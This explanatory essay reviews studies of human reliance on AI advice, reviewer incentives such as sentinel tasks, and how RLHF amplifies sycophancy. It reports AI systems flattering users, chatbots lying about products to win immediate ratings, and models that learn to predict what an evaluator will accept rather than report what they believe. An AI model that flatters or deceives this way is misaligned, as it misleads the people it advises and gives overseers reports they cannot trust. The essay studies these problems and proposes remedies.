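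In their model, a person gains at least as much by accepting the AI's answer as by solving the problem when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) + (*θ* × *P*(human) − *λ*) / (*γ* + *β*)

Here the two *P*s are the chances of being right, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer, *β* is the penalty for a wrong one, *λ* is the cost of effort, and *θ* is a bonus for solving the problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer. In the example, the threshold with no bonus is 58%, so the person accepts answers from an AI that is considerably less accurate than they are. A bonus of *λ*/*P*(human), about 1.3p, raises the threshold to 75%, so the person accepts only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are.

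Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose another from 16 categories. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three pay schemes with the same maximum payout.

| Pay scheme | Any correct answer | Bonus for solving it correctly | AI labels accepted | Accuracy |
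|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Static | 3p | 3p on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Dynamic | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The dynamic bonus helped most on images where people usually do better than the AI. With the bonus, participants accepted 13.1% of the AI's labels on these images, compared with 22.1% under standard pay, and their accuracy was 57.3% instead of 49.9%. They also accepted fewer labels on images where the AI usually does better (52.3% instead of 73.4%), but their accuracy on those images didn't suffer. They reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images.

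The evidence for reduced reliance is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the accuracy gain on images where people do better, but the gain was only 0.25 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test of a difference that size gives a t-value of about 1.4, below the usual threshold of about 2. The low p-value apparently comes from how they weighted participants. Overall reliance fell by 1.34 standard deviations, which would easily be significant in an ordinary test.

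Reliance may also have fallen less than it appeared to. Participants could click "solve", enter the label the AI had just suggested, and collect the bonus if it was right. They most often solved an image and gave the AI's label under the static bonus. Some may have honestly agreed with the AI, but some participants admitted doing it for the money. Accountants paid for "independent" reviews could likewise restate the AI system's opinion in their own words.

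### Why the two bonuses had different effects

Jain and colleagues paid participants for accuracy regardless of how they reached it, so someone who found the checker convincing had no financial reason to doubt it. Holstein and colleagues' dynamic bonus paid people to set the AI's answer aside in exactly the cases where the AI was unsure. This bonus is more precise than minority rewards in one respect, because it steers people, before they decide what to answer, towards cases where independent work is likely to help.

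The tasks also differed. People may recognise a distorted image just by looking harder, but a fact-checker who tries harder still has to know where to look and which source to trust. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and others, which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where effort makes a difference.

How the AI presented its advice may also have mattered. In the image task, the AI gave a label and a confidence level, and the label disappeared when a participant chose to solve the image. Jain and colleagues' participants could keep reading an argument for the checker's verdict. Neither study tried both kinds of bonus on the same task, so the two studies can't separate these explanations.

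The studies also measured reliance differently. Holstein and colleagues counted clicks on "accept", while Jain and colleagues looked for lower accuracy on sentences where the AI was wrong. If participants in the image task had copied every AI label by hand, reliance would have fallen to zero by the first measure and stayed the same by the second.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

More time and higher pay may not help reviewers who already know the AI system's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-generated suggestions for what to look up.

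Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims may have made participants more confident in its conclusion. For example, a wrong answer about a contract can contain several true statements about contract law, and a reviewer who checks only those statements will be reassured.

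Participants in a later wave also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 for completing each question. Accuracy was about 74% in both waves among people who didn't get the research suggestions. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus, because Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to the waves at random and also changed the instructions between them.

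Recchia and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned a language model before answering. The researchers told a randomly chosen half about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. But participants could earn it only if the same model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions when it imitated their questioning. Nobody managed this, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary pay for accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

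A separate group of ten people researched the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants in the main experiment, but their scores ranged from 50% to about 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106. Ten people are too few to show that withholding the AI's answer helps, especially without random assignment. The result suggests that seeing the answer may move everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's, including that of people who would have done better alone.

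### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

Paying reviewers for accuracy gives them less reason to check an AI system as it improves. Suppose a firm pays $1 for each correct final answer, and checking catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at 10 cents. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything earns an average of 80 cents per item, while one who checks earns 90 cents after subtracting the effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, approving everything earns an average of 99 cents, and checking still earns 90. The firm would have to pay $10 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile, and $100 if the error rate fell to 0.1%.

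Yin and colleagues prove that this problem also affects schemes other than simple payments per correct answer. For a linear scheme like the one above, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. A more complicated scheme might slow the growth, but if pay depends only on whether answers are correct, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. They say this result also applies to gold questions chosen at random and to pay for agreeing with independent reviewers.

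Their solution is to add *sentinel tasks*, hidden test items in which the AI's answer is wrong and the firm knows the right one. Suppose 5% of items are sentinels and a reviewer earns a bonus for correcting each one. Any bonus above $2 makes checking worthwhile, because a 5% chance of earning $2 is worth 10 cents, which equals the cost of the reviewer's effort. The bonuses cost the firm about 10 cents per item, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. Reviewers have to check every item carefully because any of them might be a test, just as the Gujarat auditors had to take care with every reading because they didn't know which ones the colleges would repeat.

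The firm can create sentinels by altering correct AI answers or by reusing real mistakes that earlier reviewers corrected. Altered answers are easier to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues tested their method only in simulations in which reviewers respond rationally to pay. Real reviewers might share lists of known sentinels or become careless if they rarely see one.

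Sentinels need careful design when reviewers can only approve or reject a draft. In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer earns the bonus only by supplying the right answer. But if a firm paid reviewers for rejecting bad drafts, they could catch every sentinel by rejecting everything, which would also help them avoid blame. The firm would need to include drafts known to be good and penalise reviewers who reject them.

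Sentinels could also test for protective advice. The accounting firm could take an old case in which the tax office accepted a deduction, plant two drafts, a candid one that claims the deduction and one that leaves it out, and pay a bonus to reviewers who rate the candid draft higher. At *w* = 1, the candid draft scores 0.6 points lower on a real case. With 5% sentinels, the bonus would have to exceed 0.95 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 11.4 points to change the accountant's rating. That is large, but the firm would pay it on only one case in twenty. The firm would also have to plant some cases where leaving the deduction out was right, or accountants would learn to favour every bold claim.

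### Pay and exposure are different risks

These experiments changed pay, usually by small amounts, and participants faced no lasting consequences for their mistakes. None of the experiments varied whether a bad rating could damage a reviewer's career or lead to a lawsuit.

Earlier research on people working with AI systems also focused on pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, the latest from November 2023. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 47 used both a base payment and a bonus, and most of the others used only a base payment. The review can't show whether anyone has studied career or legal risks, because it covered only monetary incentives for online workers and left out studies that used only employees.

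Exposure to blame could change how large a bonus has to be. In the image example, 1.3p was enough to offset the effort of solving a problem. Suppose a person who wrongly overrides the AI also suffers blame worth 10p, while someone who accepts a wrong AI answer suffers none. With a 0.25 chance of being wrong, overriding has an expected extra cost of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5p, and the bonus would have to rise to about 4.7p. Real reviewers could face similar blame, since American jurors blamed doctors more for harm when the doctors had overridden standard AI advice than when they had followed it.

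Online platforms offer a modest way to study the question. Recchia and colleagues admitted only people with a Prolific approval rating of at least 97% to their first experiment, and chose freelancers who had done well in a trial for their second. These workers already had a reputation to protect. With participants' consent, an experimenter could pay everyone the same but tell a randomly chosen group that poor ratings would affect future invitations, and tell the rest that ratings would have no effect on them.

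## What AI systems learn from their reviewers

A reviewer's fear of blame changes an AI system only if it creates a pattern in the ratings and the system learns that pattern in training. Researchers have studied this process mostly for flattery, where the pattern is a preference for answers that agree with the user. The mathematics also applies to protective advice, which experiments so far have not tested.

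### What an early set of ratings rewarded

Sharma and colleagues tested assistants for flattery and also looked for its source in human ratings. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

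The same ratings therefore encouraged both flattery and honesty. Sharma and colleagues tested which effect was stronger on 266 common misconceptions, comparing flattering answers that argued for the misconception with answers that explained the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic system from 2023, scored the flattering answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Human raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so people can prefer a flattering answer even when they have no opinion to defend.

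Training on this reward model had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to adapt its feedback to a user's taste and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some flattery was also present before this stage of training began, so the ratings were probably not its only source.

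### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training on a reward increases agreement and when it reduces it. Take a question on which the user holds a false belief, and let *A* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the mistake. Let *r* be an answer's reward and *k* the pressure of training, which is 1/β in Lambert's formula, so the factor e^(reward/β) becomes e^(*kr*). Training then changes the probability of agreement by

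Cov(*A*, e^(*kr*)) / E[e^(*kr*)]

where the covariance and the average both refer to the system's answers before training. The covariance is positive when e^(*kr*) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, and agreement increases in exactly those cases.

Under gentle training, e^(*kr*) is close to 1 + *kr*, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers. The difference between the two averages is the *mean reward gap*.

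Suppose a client wrongly believes that an expense is deductible, and an AI system gives four answers equally often. Two agree with the client, a clumsy one with a reward of 0 and a charming one with a reward of 3. The other two correct the client, and each has a reward of 2. The mean reward is 1.5 for agreeing and 2 for correcting, a gap of −0.5, so gentle training should make agreement rarer.

| Training pressure *k* | Share of answers that agree with the client |
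|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 79% |

Gentle training reduces agreement slightly, but stronger training increases it. At *k* = 1, the charming answer has an e^(*kr*) of 20.1, compared with 7.4 for each correction and 1 for the clumsy answer. The average is 10.5 for the agreeing answers and 7.4 for the corrections. A developer who checked only average rewards would miss this, because under strong training a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

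The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. The reward model converts the share of raters who prefer each answer into log odds, which give lopsided votes extra weight. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log odds in favor of the agreeing answer are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward even though most raters preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons.

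*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also reports how often real reward models favour agreement. The researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was instructed to agree or correct, so answers that a system writes without such instructions might score differently.

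The paper's proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ = (1/*k*) × ln(average e^(*kr*) of agreeing answers / average e^(*kr*) of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the example at *k* = 1, the penalty is ln(10.54/7.39) = 0.36, and agreement returns to 50%. The charming answer still scores higher than the clumsy one, because the penalty doesn't affect the ranking within each group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

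The penalty does not remove any agreement the system showed before training. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement reliably, and the system could learn to agree through hints or selective framing that the program misses. The paper does not test the penalty, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced flattery.

### Replacing agreement with exposure

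The covariance formula holds for any feature of an answer, so *A* could also mark drafts that lower a reviewer's exposure. Any conclusion about such drafts is an inference, because the experiments measured only agreement with users. In the tax example at *w* = 1, the protective draft's reward is 0.6 higher. A penalty of 0.6 on protective drafts would prevent the increase at any training pressure, because each group contains only one draft.

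This penalty would be harder to apply than the one for agreement. It should apply only when the protective draft is the worse advice, or it would also discourage justified caution. Researchers who use factual questions know when the user is wrong, but nobody knows which draft is better on an open tax question. The firm could estimate the penalty from old claims on which the tax office has ruled, but those include only claims that somebody was willing to file.

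The effect of exposure may also be harder to notice in a reward model than a bias towards agreement, because it doesn't change direction with the user's opinion. It favours leaving the deduction out for every client, which can look like prudence to a developer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that flattery is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people may reward answers that match their own mistakes. The risk of rewarding advice that protects the reviewer may likewise be greatest when accountants rate drafts they will have to sign. Using a separate rater may not remove this risk, because that rater would still answer to an employer.

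### Advice that people rate too highly

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, whose members had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that sided either with them or with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

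The table shows how the people who received flattering advice differed from the rest. The first two rows are differences on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

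Training a system on these quality ratings would reward it for telling people they had done nothing wrong. The experiments measured people's intentions right after the advice, so they can't show whether any relationships suffered. In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat participants' actions as unjustified, whatever they had done, so some of its lower ratings may reflect unfair criticism. The first experiment avoids this problem because the critical response matched the forum's verdict.

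The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title adds an experiment with 801 people. Telling participants that the advice came from a human rather than an AI system made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues report that participants used such terms for the flattering chatbot about as often as for the critical one. An accountant might likewise sincerely call a protective draft balanced, so asking reviewers whether advice seemed biased may not reveal much.

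Apologizing means admitting fault, so in a sense the flattering advice also lowered people's risk. But the researchers deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts and did not vary the consequences of apologizing.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People might rate advice more accurately after seeing its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on such ratings. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot knows their features. The customer questions it and then buys one or none.

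In ordinary training, the customer rates the service before finding out whether the television has 8K resolution. In *hindsight simulation*, a language model first simulates what happens next, so the customer knows the resolution when giving a rating. A language model also played the customer. It visited two shops and chose the one with the better service, and the researchers collected 10,000 such choices to train the chatbots for each task.

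A chatbot can earn a high immediate rating by falsely telling a customer that a cheap television is 8K, because the customer expects to be happy with the television. The lie doesn't change the television, so it doesn't raise a rating given after the customer learns the truth.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. The cheapest suitable product scored 1, a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. In one simulation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings achieved average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18.

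The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their needs, and everyone then gave a second rating.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Purchase score | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
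| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, although one had served its customers much worse. A company with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot, and more raters would not have helped.

These people tested the finished chatbots but did not provide the ratings used to train them. In a separate check, the language model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That supports using it in place of shoppers, though ten scenarios are few and the majority choice doesn't show how many people disagreed. The check is no evidence that a language model would rate tax advice the way an accountant with a career to protect would.

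### What simulated outcomes leave out

Liang and colleagues describe a case in which hindsight training failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the available models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks, and never learned about the cheaper model, so the simulated outcome gave no cause for complaint. The researchers also tried a version of hindsight that gives the customer all the relevant information.

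A simulation that shows only what happens when the client follows the advice would favor tax advice that protects the reviewer. If the client is told to leave out an expense and does so, the simulation shows no trouble with the tax office, and the advice appears to have worked. A fair simulation would also have to show what would have happened if the client had claimed the expense, which real returns never show.

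But a tax simulator would have to predict an official's decision correctly, whereas the researchers' own data showed whether a television had 8K resolution. If the simulator were trained on the files of cautious firms, it might predict too many disputes and make protective advice look better than it is. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't reward a chatbot for misleading customers, since the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told them. Errors could still teach the chatbot to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

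Rating drafts after the outcome is known doesn't necessarily stop reviewers' exposure to blame from affecting the scores either. Suppose accountants at *w* = 1 score each draft after learning what happened, including whether they were blamed. They rate the candid draft highly when the claim succeeds and very poorly when it fails. On average, the candid draft still scores 4 and the protective draft 4.6.

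The result changes if the accountants only choose the better draft. They would probably choose the candid one in the 80% of cases where the claim succeeds, and the reward model would learn to favour it. A choice doesn't record how much worse the losing draft was, so the accountant's heavy loss from blame counts no more than a mild preference. Unfortunately, the same is true of the client's losses, so these choices would still favour claiming even if one claim in five led to a ruinous penalty.

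Another advantage of simulated cases is that an invented client cannot sue. If the employer also promised not to judge accountants on these ratings, they would face almost no risk. They might still rate cautiously out of habit, as doctors might be cautious when treating soldiers who cannot sue them.

### Learning to predict the reviewer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that know things their developers cannot observe. In its main example, a system answers questions about the weather. The developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so they cannot check an answer about sunshine before rewarding it.

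There is a proof that no training method based only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback during training is correct. One system might report what it believes, and another might predict which answer the evaluator would accept. As long as the evaluator is right, both give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on questions the evaluator would get wrong.

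The theorem means that ordinary feedback can't guarantee an honest system, though it may still happen to produce one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

Mistaken feedback makes the problem worse because an honest system then also receives less approval during training. Suppose a system can identify which draft would serve the client best in each of 100 cases, and exposed accountants prefer a different draft in 30 of them. A system that always gives its honest assessment gets approval 70 times, while one that predicts the accountants' preferences gets it 100 times, so training favours the second.

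If the firm removed the accountants' exposure and all 100 ratings became correct, both systems would earn the same reward. The firm would no longer be rewarding protective advice, but it could not be sure which system it had trained. The difference might appear only in a new kind of case where reviewers would be wrong.

### The GPT-4o update and later tests

OpenAI said that the changes in its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had probably weakened the main reward signal. The mean reward gap helps show how this could increase flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scored corrections 0.5 higher than agreement on average, while the new reward based on users' clicks scored agreement 0.8 higher. Gentle training on the sum would then increase agreement, even though the main reward still scored corrections higher. OpenAI could test this explanation by scoring the same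 agreeing and correcting answers with each reward separately.

Withdrawing the update could not have removed flattery that predated it. The flattering responses in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months before the update. That version's responses to all four posts said that the writer was not in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025. In 2,000 forum posts where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. On a separate set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear position, though most of a typical model's responses took none. Newer models may behave differently.

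None of these tests involved advice to a reviewer who could lose a job or a lawsuit by approving it. They involved forum writers asking whether they had behaved badly and shoppers looking for a television. High rates of flattery in such tests don't show that a system gives advice that protects its reviewers, and reducing flattery might leave that advice unchanged.

The reward-gap test is an inexpensive way to check for protective advice because it requires training only reward models, not a full AI system. If a firm had randomly shielded half of its accountants from blame, it could train one reward model on the shielded accountants' ratings and another on the unshielded accountants' ratings. Both models would score the same 64 candid and 64 protective drafts for each of several hundred tax questions. If the model trained on the unshielded accountants' ratings favoured protective drafts more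 strongly, exposure to blame would have affected the reward.
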